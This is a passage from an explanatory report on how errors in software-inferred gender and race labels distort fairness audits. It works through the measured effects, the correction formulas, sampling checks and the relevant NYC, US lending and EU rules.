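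In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested how well software infers gender from photographs of transgender people. They collected 2,450 clear Instagram pictures, each with a single, mostly visible face. There were 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They sent the pictures to commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

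| Hashtag | Average correct | Lowest service | Highest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% | 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% | 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% | 76.0% |

The researchers set accuracy for the other three hashtags at 0% without running the test, because the services could return only male or female (or, at Clarifai, masculine or feminine).

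Hashtags are self-identified labels, but imprecise ones. Some of the people who used #man may have been transgender, and people who post under #transman may not look like trans men in general. Still, the differences are too large for a few ambiguous hashtags to explain, and the software was tested under good conditions, with clear pictures. The results come from old versions of the services.

Discarding labels with low scores would not have removed all the errors. Clarifai labeled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket as masculine with a score of 0.951, so a 90% cut-off would have kept the wrong label. Errors depend on skin color as well as gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that error rates in Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* test reached 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men.

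Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that face software should let people correct its label, as they would correct a stranger who called them "sir". That would help someone standing in front of a screen, but not the people in a scraped photo collection, who don't know that the software has labeled them. And if someone is present to correct the label, the system could ask for their gender instead of inferring it.

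Few newer tests compare inferred labels with people's own answers, because few datasets include those answers. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, found only a few earlier fairness datasets with both consent and self-reported labels. Their dataset, FHIBE, has 10,318 images of 1,981 people.

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four of them on generated pictures of faceless people at work, 60 for each of 15 occupations. A person had checked every picture and discarded any with a visible sign of gender. One prompt asked the model to describe what the person was doing, and another asked it to guess whether the person was male or female. The second prompt didn't offer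 the correct answer, which is that nobody can tell. The paper concluded that the models suppress female representations when the picture is ambiguous.

Researchers who use such a model as an annotator should at least include "unknown" among the answers, as the Hugging Face study did for names. The same advice applies to much larger projects, such as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which automatically labels images from the web.

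### Voices

*Streaming Speaker Change Detection and Gender Classification for Transducer-Based Multi-Talker Speech Translation* (2025) reports 98.9% accuracy for a system that labels speakers' gender while translating their speech. As with faces, average accuracy can be that high even when the software makes many errors on people whose voices are unusual for their gender.

Newer speech models process the words and the sound together, and the words can lead them to label the speaker's gender incorrectly. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on passages about topics that people associate with women, such as nurseries, topics they associate with men, and neutral topics. None of the passages revealed the speaker's gender. A speech program read each one aloud in a male and a female voice, in English, Spanish and Mandarin, which gave 180 recordings. Each model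 was asked to give the speaker's gender in one word.

This is how often each model's answer contradicted the voice:

| Model | Topic fits the voice | Topic clashes, English | Topic clashes, Spanish | Topic clashes, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
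| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% |

The 2% shows that GPT-4o-audio can tell the voices apart, but when a male voice talked about a feminine topic, the model's answer matched the topic. Each figure for a clash between voice and topic comes from about 20 recordings, so the differences between languages are uncertain, but the overall effect was in the same direction for all five models. Moving the topic one step, from masculine to neutral or from neutral to feminine, multiplied the odds of the answer "female" by 1.7 to 24. If a model would otherwise answer "female" 20% of the time, multiplying the odds by 24 raises that to 86%.

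Liu and colleagues used synthetic voices, so a "wrong" answer is one that didn't match how the voice was meant to sound. For a real speaker, a label based on the voice would still record only perceived gender. A label that changes with the topic measures even that poorly, because the topic is not evidence of anyone's gender.

The models also assigned gender without being asked to. When Liu and colleagues had them summarize each passage in the third person, 92% of the summaries included a gendered pronoun, and the choice of "he" or "she" tended to follow the topic. A researcher who uses a speech model to summarize recorded interviews could therefore add inferred gender labels to the data without intending to. The safest fix is to give the model each person's pronouns or tell it to write "the speaker".

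### People who do not exist

People in generated images have no gender identity to report, so a label can only record the gender that viewers perceive. Comparing the software's labels with human judgments is therefore not circular for these images.

For *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had three image generators each make 20 pictures from each of 100 descriptions of people, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Two people labeled the 6,000 images independently and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86. They labeled about 64% of the images male and 24% female. They couldn't determine a gender in the other 12% or so, for example because the picture showed several people, nobody, or somebody's back.

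For each description, the researchers then calculated how far the images were from an even split:

bias = |men − women| / (men + women)

A set of 15 men and five women scores 0.5, and a set of 20 men scores 1. The least biased generator, Dreamlike, averaged 0.63 over all 100 descriptions. The table below shows how seven automatic detectors did at labeling the same images. Its last column compares each detector's bias score for Dreamlike with the score from human labels.

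| Detector | Clear images it kept | Men labeled correctly | Women labeled correctly | Error in Dreamlike's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −4.9% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +4.9% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 98.1% | 77.1% | −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 98.8% | 81.4% | −2.9% |
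| FairFace | 98.4% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% |

Every detector was more accurate on men than on women. The most accurate one, CLIP-Prob, gave the worst estimate of bias. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and keeps an image only if the score for one gender is at least 90%. That rule discarded four fifths of the clear images and made Dreamlike, the least biased image generator, look like the second most biased.

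The formula probably makes this worse. CLIP-Prob kept about three images per description on average. If a generator draws men and women equally often and only three of its images remain, the score can be 1 (all the same gender) or 0.33 (two against one), but never 0. It averages 0.5 even though the generator has no bias.

MiVOLO, by contrast, mislabeled almost a fifth of the women, yet its overall scores were close to the human ones. It did noticeably worse on individual descriptions, so some of its errors must have canceled out in the average. Lyu and colleagues built a better detector that removes images with no clear face or with several people, then applies CLIP to the rest. Its scores were within 1.3% of the human ones for all three generators.

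The human labels involve choices too. If the two annotators still disagreed about gender after discussion, Lyu and colleagues classed the image as low quality, the same category they used for images with no person in them. A sharp picture of an androgynous person could therefore be left out of the count, and a generator that produced many such pictures would be scored only on its other images. A separate label for disagreement would keep these pictures in the count.

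*Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) defines "gender" as biological sex in its instructions to listeners. But the voices were synthetic and had no sex, so listeners could only report whether each one sounded like a man or a woman.

Generated text is sometimes easier to label, because a story can state a character's gender outright. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models invent people in German. It then labelled each person's gender using a program that counted gendered words and a language model that read the whole text. If their labels differed, the person was labelled "unknown". The researchers checked 240 texts themselves and found that the method was right 95% of the time overall, but only 77% of the time when the label was "unknown".

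Sometimes the only evidence of gender is a name invented by a language model. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) ran such names through genderize.io and NamSor, which disagreed on 3.5% of the English names and 13.2% of the Persian ones. The researchers settled the disagreements with Iran's official register of names. That is a reasonable way to decide how Persian speakers would read a name, and an invented person has no self-identified gender to check it against.

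## How label errors change the result of a bias audit

A bias audit compares group averages, and a wrong label puts a person's result into the wrong average. If a tool that infers gender from names labels a woman as a man, her result counts toward the men's average instead of the women's. The effect on the measured gap between men and women depends on whether people with wrong labels fare about as well as other people of their gender.

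### Errors unrelated to outcomes

Suppose a hiring program passes 50% of men and 40% of women, a true gap of 10 points. The company never asked applicants their gender, so its auditor uses a tool that infers gender from names. The tool mislabels some applicants, but the mislabeled women pass at the same 40% rate as other women, and the mislabeled men pass at the same 50% rate as other men.

Let w be the label precision for women, meaning the share of people labeled women who are women, and let m be the label precision for men. If men's true pass rate is a and women's is b, each measured rate is a mixture of the two:

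measured rate for "women" = w × b + (1 − w) × a

measured rate for "men" = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

measured gap = (w + m − 1) × (a − b) = (w + m − 1) × true gap

With perfect labels, w and m are both 1 and the audit measures the true gap. If the tool labelled applicants at random in an evenly split pool, both would be 0.5 and the measured gap would be zero. Real tools fall in between, so errors of this kind shrink the measured gap.

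*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces the result to a 1973 paper by Aigner. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for fairness tests that also covers audits comparing error rates, such as how often a program rejects qualified women and qualified men. For these audits, the auditor needs the label precisions among qualified applicants, which may differ from those in the whole pool.

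In the marathon results of Sebo and colleagues, tabulated earlier, genderize.io has a precision of 0.93 for "woman" and 0.91 for "man". The multiplier is 0.93 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.84, so the auditor would measure a gap of 8.4 points instead of 10.

### Why small groups lose the most

Half of the marathon sample were women. Precision changes with the make-up of the pool, even if the tool mislabels the same share of women and the same share of men as before:

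| Women's share of the pool | Precision of "woman" | Precision of "man" | Measured gap when the true gap is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.98 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.99 | 4.2 |

In the last row, a pool of 10,000 applicants has 500 women and 9,500 men. The tool correctly labels about 453 of the women, but it also labels about 602 men as women, so most of the people labeled as women in the audit are men. An engineering firm and a nursing agency could get labels of very different quality from the same tool because their applicant pools have different shares of women.

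Farahat found this pattern in job ads that a language model had labeled as remote or not. In the part of the data where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly flagged only 10 of 3,502 non-remote ads (0.3%), but those ten made up 38% of the ads it flagged. The model's labels were checked against a field that employers fill in. Farahat later read the ads and found that most such "errors" across the whole dataset were the employers' mistakes, though real errors by the model would produce the same percentages.

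The formula also applies to self-reports. In the earlier questionnaire where half of the people recorded as transgender had ticked the box by mistake, an audit would measure a 20-point gap between transgender people and everyone else as 10 points.

Uneven precision can also distort comparisons between groups of women. Lockhart and colleagues found that genderize.io had error rates of 43% for Chinese women scholars and 13% for Chinese men. In an evenly split pool, those rates give a precision of 0.81 for the label "woman" and 0.67 for "man", and a multiplier of 0.48. For European names, the tool's error rate is about 2.4% and the multiplier is about 0.95. If a program disadvantaged Chinese and European women equally, by 10 points, the audit would report a gap of 4.8 points for Chinese applicants and 9.5 for Europeans. A reader could easily conclude that the program treated Chinese women better.

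### A verdict that flips

Suppose the program passes 50% of men and 39% of women. The ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. With genderize.io's precisions in an evenly split pool, the audit gets different figures:

| | Men | Women | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rates | 50.0% | 39.0% | 0.78 | Fails |
| Measured pass rates | 49.0% | 39.7% | 0.81 | Passes |

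Both rows describe the same program. With these precisions, any program with a true ratio between about 0.77 and 0.80 would pass. If women were 20% of the pool, a program with a true ratio as low as 0.74 would pass.

Label errors rarely change the verdict when the ratio is far below the threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measured a ratio of 0.078 between the sexes for a standard classifier on Adult, a widely used income dataset. The same label precisions would raise that to about 0.15, nearly double but still a clear failure.

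Errors unrelated to outcomes can hide a gap but can't create one. If a program fails the rule on labels with such errors, it would also fail on correct labels, apart from sampling error, but a pass is weaker evidence. This reasoning holds only if the errors are unrelated to outcomes, which an auditor can't confirm from the labels alone.

### Outcome-related label error

The people a tool mislabels are often unusual in ways that also affect how other systems treat them. For example, face software may handle a woman badly if she is someone annotators take for a man. Label error is outcome-related when it is more common among people whom the audited system treats unusually well or badly.

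Suppose an auditor tests a system on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, using labels that are wrong for 100 of the women:

| | People | System errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labeled women | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Women labeled men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Men, all labeled men | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The system's true error rate is 9.5% for women and 6% for men. The audit measures error rates of 5% for the 900 people labeled women and 10% for the 1,100 labeled men, so the system appears to be worse for men. The company might respond by collecting more data on men, even though the system makes errors more often for women.

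Two quick checks would not reveal the problem, because the labels are right for 95% of the people and everyone labeled a woman is a woman. The formula for unrelated errors would predict a measured gap of 3.2 points against women, slightly less than the true 3.5, but the measured gap is 5 points against men.

Farahat gives an exact formula that allows for such errors. If the gap is the women's rate minus the men's, and the tool mislabels only women, then:

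measured gap = (w + m − 1) × true gap + k × d

Here d is the rate for correctly labeled women minus the rate for mislabeled women. The weight k is w × u + (1 − m) × (1 − u), where u is the share of women labeled men. In the example, u is 0.1, k is 0.18 and d is −45 points. The second term is −8.2 points, which changes 3.2 to −5. If the tool also mislabels men, a similar term applies to them.

The weight is larger than the share of mislabeled women because each mislabeled woman affects both averages. Moving the 100 women from the women's group to the men's lowers the women's average from 9.5% to 5% and raises the men's from 6% to 10%.

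The two averages can even be equal. If the system's error rate for men were 0.5% instead of 6%, the audit would show 5% for both groups, although the true rate for women would be 19 times the rate for men. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that fairness measured on a predicted attribute does not guarantee fairness on the true one.

In Farahat's main test, on 35,618 job ads from LinkedIn, remote jobs paid about 15% more than comparable jobs, but the model's labels showed a difference of only about 9%. The model rarely flagged an ad wrongly, so anyone doing the usual check, reading a sample of the flagged ads, would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote ads, often long ones that mentioned remote work only once, and those tended to be for better-paid jobs. About two thirds of the bias came from which ads the model missed, and the rest from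 how many it missed.

### A test with real incomes

Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, show how name-based gender labels affect a pay comparison. They took 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers from 1920 whose gender was already recorded in an archival dataset and had a simple program guess it from their names. The program was right 81% of the time. It almost never labeled a man as a woman, but it labeled 32.8% of the women as men.

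Women's typical income was about 44% of men's by the archival labels and about 49% by the program's labels. On the study's logarithmic scale, the gap shrank by 13%, from 0.822 to 0.713.

The published rates allow a rough check of whether these errors were related to income. They imply that about 55% of the taxpayers were women, and that only about 71% of the people labeled men were men. If the errors had been unrelated to income, the gap would have shrunk by almost a third, to about 0.56. It shrank much less, so the women whose names the program missed probably earned more than the other women. The link between the errors and income offset some of the shrinkage, which someone with only the program's labels could not have known.

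### When the wrong label follows marriage

Some label errors are related to outcomes because of how people get their names. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) used voter records from six US states that ask voters their race to study software that infers race from surnames and addresses. Although the labels concern race, the errors fall mostly on women and distort comparisons between women and men.

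When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, the software often assigns her his race. About 13% of Asian women in the records shared the surname of a partner of another race. Among Asian women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with such a partner, the software classified only 13.5% correctly. When Dasanaike gave it their earlier surnames, it classified 40.1% correctly.

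These women also differed politically from other Asian women. As a result, a standard method for estimating group differences from inferred race nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters. Dasanaike shows that the bias is the product of three quantities, so it disappears if any of them is zero: how common such surnames are among the group's women, how much less likely the software is to label those women correctly, and how far their outcomes differ from other women's.

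The same label errors can exaggerate a gender gap in one outcome and understate it in another. When Dasanaike repeated a national study of voter turnout with corrected surnames, the estimated gender gap among Asian voters more than tripled, so the errors had apparently hidden most of it. The same flaw had exaggerated the gap in party support.

Self-reports can also contain errors that are related to the outcome. Such errors probably produced the 2021 census finding that transgender people in England and Wales were more likely to have no qualifications.

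### When hard labels exaggerate a gap

A hard label puts each person in one category, even if the software gives that category only a 60% probability. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for car loans about their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. They used this method to support a $98 million fine against one lender, and critics then found that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) tried to explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

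Their simplest example has two neighborhoods. A lender approves everyone in the rich one and nobody in the poor one, whatever their race. The auditor labels people by the majority group in their neighborhood:

| Neighborhood | Group A | Group B | Approved | Label for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | 100% | A |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | 0% | B |

In a hypothetical audit, a lender approves 70 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, a true gap of 40 percentage points. The auditor mislabels the 30 approved members of group B as A and the 30 rejected members of group A as B. The audit therefore finds approval rates of 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points.

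In a second example, the lender favors group B within each neighborhood. It approves 80% of group B and 70% of group A in the rich neighborhood, and 30% of group B and 20% of group A in the poor one. Group A's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher, because more of its members live in the rich neighborhood. The labels make this gap appear to be 46 points.

The same thing could happen with gender. Suppose a tool guesses applicants' gender from their occupation, labeling engineers men and nurses women, and an auditor uses those labels to audit a program that prefers engineers. With 70 male and 30 female engineers, and 30 male and 70 female nurses, the figures would be the same as in the first example. Because the tool and the program both respond to occupation, the gender gap in the audit would partly reflect the program's preference for engineers.

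Chen and colleagues worked out when this happens. If men have the advantage, hard labels overstate the gap when two conditions hold:

- Within each gender, people labeled men do at least as well as people who are not.
- Within each label, women do at least as well as men.

At least one of these differences must be nonzero for hard labels to distort the gap. If both conditions are reversed, hard labels understate the gap. If the conditions have opposite effects, the result depends on how many people each one affects. Errors unrelated to outcomes are a special case in which the label makes no difference within a gender, men do better within each label, and the measured gap is too small.

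They then tested the theory on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' own reports of their race. Labels based on neighborhood overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black and Hispanic ones. The Black applicants whom the method labeled Black were those in mostly Black areas, and they had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere.

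A stricter cut-off exaggerated the gaps even more. When Chen and colleagues raised the required confidence from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and those who still had one were even less typical of their groups. They warn against treating the lower cut-off as safer, because its error was smaller only because two biases partly canceled out. Counting each person fractionally, say as 0.7 of one group and 0.3 of the other, understated the gaps instead.

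### New results on inferred race

Three papers from 2026 measured how much a result changes when inferred labels replace self-reports. All three concern race, because several US states publish voter files with self-reported race.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with car insurance prices for their area, age and gender. Monthly premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters using self-reported race, and $3.42 higher using inferred race.

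To separate the two effects of label error, one test gave every voter the average premium for their self-reported race and then sorted the voters by inferred race. This removed any link between a voter's label error and their own premium, and the gap fell to $1.71. Label errors unrelated to premiums would therefore have hidden more than a third of the true gap, but the actual errors were related to premiums and raised the estimate well above it. The software is more likely to label people Black in areas with many Black residents, where premiums tended to be higher. The estimated gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were slightly too small.

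The prices in this test came from a website's averages, and two voters of the same age and gender in the same area always had the same premium. Since location affects both the premium and the race label by construction, the link between them may be stronger than in real insurance bills. But the exaggeration remained after adjusting for age, gender, and neighborhood income and poverty. The difference was $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by inferred race.

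Pipal and colleagues found large distortions in the other direction. In their sample of North Carolina voters, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 points. Hard labels from each tool they tested understated this gap by 36% to 65%, reducing it to about 19 to 34 points. They tested gender labels only for accuracy, so the study doesn't show how the same tools would affect a measured gender gap.

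Hard labels distorted some comparisons much more than others within a single audit in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026). Kurbucz studied voter turnout among 464,700 people in one North Carolina county, using surnames to infer race. Hard labels shrank the turnout gaps between White voters and Hispanic and Asian voters by about a fifth, and the much smaller gap between White and Black voters by almost half.

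An audit with more than two gender categories also has no single multiplier that applies to every gap. For example, a dataset might contain 490 women, 490 men and 20 non-binary people, and a system might err on 5% of the women and men but 40% of the non-binary people. A tool with two labels might label ten of the non-binary people as women and the other ten as men. The audit would then show an error rate of 5.7% for both groups and no gap, although the true difference between non-binary people and everyone else is 35 points.

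The size of these race results probably doesn't carry over to gender. Women and men are usually groups of similar size, which keeps label precision higher, and a first name reveals less about a person's neighborhood than a surname and address do. But first names reveal a lot about age and national origin, and a hiring or lending system may respond to both.

### People with no label

Dropping people who have no label can also change the gap. Suppose a company has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and a fifth of each group have Chinese names:

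| | Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 men and 800 women with other names | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 200 men and 200 women with Chinese names | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Everyone | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

An auditor who drops all the Chinese names because the tool is unreliable on them will exclude the women with the worst results and report a gap of 5 points instead of 8.

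Pipal and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind with Claude Haiku, which labeled the race of only about half of the voters in their test. The true difference in average age between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, but Haiku's labels made it 10.3 years. Most of the extra six years came from the voters Haiku left unlabeled. It answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so those it did label as Black were younger on average than Black voters overall.

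### Margins of error

Audits also vary by chance, and for small groups this can matter more than the label errors. Suppose an audit includes 80 non-binary people and the system makes errors on eight of them, a rate of 10%. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p in a sample of n people is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a system has a 10% error rate in a sample of 80 non-binary people, the margin of error is about 6.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3.4% to 16.6%. If its error rate for everyone else is 6%, the audit can't establish whether the system makes more errors for non-binary people. Quadrupling the sample to 320 would only halve the margin, to 3.3 points.

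The formula is rough for small samples. The Wilson method, which suits them better, gives a range of about 5% to 18.5% for the same data. The simple formula fails when there are no errors. If the system makes no mistakes on 20 people, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a true error rate of up to about 14% is still plausible.

The margin for a gap is wider than the margin for either group's rate because both rates are uncertain. The 15-point gap in the first screening example, with 200 women and 200 men, has a margin of about 9.7 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points.

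The next table returns to the program with a true gap of 10 points, which genderize.io's errors reduce to 8.4, and shows what an auditor would typically find with samples of different sizes:

| People in each labeled group | Typical measured gap | Margin | Range | Includes the true gap of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 | 13.7 | −5.3 to 22.1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 to 12.7 | Yes |
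| 10,000 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 7.0 to 9.8 | No |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 8.0 to 8.8 | No |

With 1,000 people in each group, the error from wrong labels is small compared with the margin of error. With 100,000, the auditor would report a narrow range that excludes the true value. In Kurbucz's simulations, the range from hard labels was 39% narrower than the range from the full probabilities, and it contained the true value only 1% of the time.

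Label errors also make real gaps harder to detect. If they shrink a gap to 84% of its size, an auditor needs about 1.4 times as many people to find it with the same confidence. In the pool with 5% women, where the gap shrinks to 42%, the auditor needs more than five times as many.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that comparing audit results before and after some labels go missing requires a baseline, because the results also vary for ordinary reasons. One way to get a baseline is to draw many random samples of the same size from the complete data, rerun the audit on each and see how much the gap varies. If the gap usually varies by three points, a two-point change after the labels go missing is no evidence that the missing labels caused it.

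## Running an audit when self-reports are missing

Many companies never ask applicants or customers for their gender, and some people decline to answer when asked. An auditor can fill the gaps with externally assigned labels, but some laws forbid this and others require it, so the auditor first has to find out which rules apply.

### What the rules allow

New York City forbids inferred labels in the bias audits it requires of employers. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not fill in missing demographic data or infer it with software. In *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law*, the law firm Gibson Dunn contrasts this ban with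 the looser rules for the EEO-1, a federal workforce report for which employers may record race or ethnicity by observation.

An employer with too little data of its own can rely on an audit of other employers' records, as long as it contributes its own records or has never used the software. It can also use test data. The city has set no standard for test data, though the published summary must explain where the data came from. An employer could therefore submit invented CVs under women's and men's names, as in the Laura and Peter experiment, but this method can't detect gaps that names don't cause. The ban on using guessed genders in the audit may thus lead employers to test the software on invented applicants instead of real ones.

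DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and reports how many people were left out because their category is unknown. The auditor may skip the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate. The worked examples have rows only for male and female, with none for applicants who answer "non-binary".

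Groups that combine race and gender can be so small that one wrong label changes the result. In one of the city's examples, the software selected seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, or 41.2%. That is 0.79 of the rate for white men, the group with the highest rate, and just below the four-fifths threshold. The software also selected 11 of 24 Native American or Alaska Native men. If one of those 11 was a woman mislabeled as a man, the women's figure becomes eight of 18 and the ratio rises to 0.85, above the threshold.

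The rule took effect in July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The law also does not require employers to act on a gap found in the audit, although ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies.

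US mortgage lenders work under nearly the opposite rule. They must ask every applicant for their ethnicity, race and sex, and applicants may decline. CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, the instructions from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tells lenders what to do next:

| How the person applied | What the lender reports if the person doesn't give their sex |
|---|---|
| In person or by video | Male or female, judged by appearance or surname, with a flag showing that the lender judged it |
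| By mail, telephone, or internet without video | That the applicant did not provide it |

Surnames rarely indicate sex in the United States, so the lender's staff will usually go by appearance. The flag on these assigned labels lets an auditor calculate the gap with and without them. It misses some external labels because an applicant may answer for an absent co-applicant. Blanks come mostly from people who applied remotely, so dropping them changes the mix of people in the audit, which matters if remote applicants have different approval rates.

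In January 2026 America First Legal, a conservative nonprofit law firm, asked the Bureau to abolish the whole collection (Orrick, *CFPB receives rulemaking petition to remove Regulation C*, 2026). Its *Petition to Rescind Rule Collecting Race and Sex Information* argues that the data invite discrimination and lawsuits over unequal outcomes. It also objects that lenders must assign categories by sight "when applicants exercise their right not to respond". That objection has some force, since the lender records a guess after the applicant has declined to answer. The argument for the rule is that without it, people who decline would drop out of the comparison, and a lender whose staff discouraged answers would be harder to audit. In February the Bureau sought to extend the existing collection (CFPB, 2026), which does not decide the petition.

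EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data such as health, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Sex and gender are not among them, so an ordinary gender column needs a lawful basis but not a special exception. A column showing who is transgender may need one, because it may reveal something about a person's health or sex life. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems, so an auditor should check which version is in force.

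In Deldits (March 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that authorities must correct inaccurate data about gender identity, and that they may ask for reasonable evidence but not for proof of surgery. Hungary had registered an Iranian refugee, a transgender man, as female, and refused to change the entry without such proof. The Court also tied accuracy to the purpose of the record. If the register existed to identify the man, the relevant fact was the gender he lived in, not the one recorded at birth. An external label in a column headed "gender" could therefore be legally as well as statistically inaccurate. Heading the column "gender inferred from first name" and deleting it after the audit lowers the risk.

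### Checking a sample

Where the rules allow external labels, the auditor needs to know how often they are wrong in this dataset. Auditors usually find out by asking a random sample of people with each label their gender. The hiring program from the last section passes 50% of men and 40% of women. Suppose its auditor asks 200 people labeled women and 200 labeled men. If 186 of those labeled women are women and 182 of those labeled men are men, the label precisions are 0.93 and 0.91.

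Estimating the precision of gender labels from a survey assumes that the people who reply are typical of the people asked. Suppose the auditor writes to 1,000 people labeled women, of whom 930 are women and 70 are men. If 20% of the women reply but only 10% of the men do, perhaps because men throw away letters meant for a woman, the auditor hears from 186 women and seven men, and the precision appears to be 96% instead of 93%. Lockhart and colleagues got replies from only 14% of the scholars they contacted, so this kind of bias is a practical worry.

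The sample must also come from the pool under audit. In the earlier pool with 5% women, genderize.io shrank a 10-point gap to 4.2 points. An auditor who divided 4.2 by the marathon multiplier of 0.84 would report a gap of 5 points, half its actual size.

People may be reluctant to give this information to the company that is judging them. Bogen lists ways to handle such data that can help, including giving it to a separate team and storing only combined totals. If the team that runs the hiring software never sees the 400 answers, applicants have less to fear from replying.

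### Correcting the gap

With the two precisions, w for women and m for men, the auditor can reverse the shrinkage formula:

corrected gap = measured gap / (w + m − 1)

In the example, 8.4 / 0.84 = 10 points. The precisions are estimates from 200 people each, so the multiplier has its own margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 200) = 0.053

The multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 0.787 to 0.893, which puts the corrected gap between about 9.4 and 10.7 points. With 10,000 people under each label, chance variation in the measured gap widens that range to about 8.2 to 11.8 points.

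The correction fails when label errors are related to outcomes. In the last section's audit with 100 mislabeled women, the measured gap was five points against men, but the true gap was 3.5 points against women. The precisions are 1 and 0.91, so the correction divides the measured gap by 0.91. This increases the gap to 5.5 points against men, because dividing by a positive number can't change which group appears worse off.

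A better check samples people by outcome as well as by label. In the same audit, suppose that the auditor finds out the gender of everyone the system got wrong and of a few hundred of the others:

| Label | System's result | People | Share who are women | Estimated women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Error | 45 | 100% | 45 |
| Woman | Correct | 855 | 100% | 855 |
| Man | Error | 110 | 45% | 50 |
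| Man | Correct | 990 | 5% | 50 |

The last column adds up to 1,000 women, 95 of whom had an error, so their rate is 9.5%. The other 1,000 people are men with 60 errors, or 6%. The auditor has recovered the true gap of 3.5 points without assuming anything about how the label errors arise. If the 5% in the last row comes from asking 200 people, the estimated gap could range from about 3 to 4 points.

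Auditors usually need to ask more people than that. In the hiring program with 10,000 people under each label, suppose the auditor divides the same 400 questions differently, asking 100 each of the "women" who passed, the "women" who failed, the "men" who passed and the "men" who failed. The corrected gap is again 10 points on average, but the check alone now leaves a margin of about five points either way, compared with less than one under the simple correction. Both designs ask the same questions and get the same number of answers, so most of the precision in "9.4 to 10.7" comes from the assumption that errors are unrelated to outcomes. Without that assumption, the auditor would have to ask about 1,600 people to get a margin of 2.5 points.

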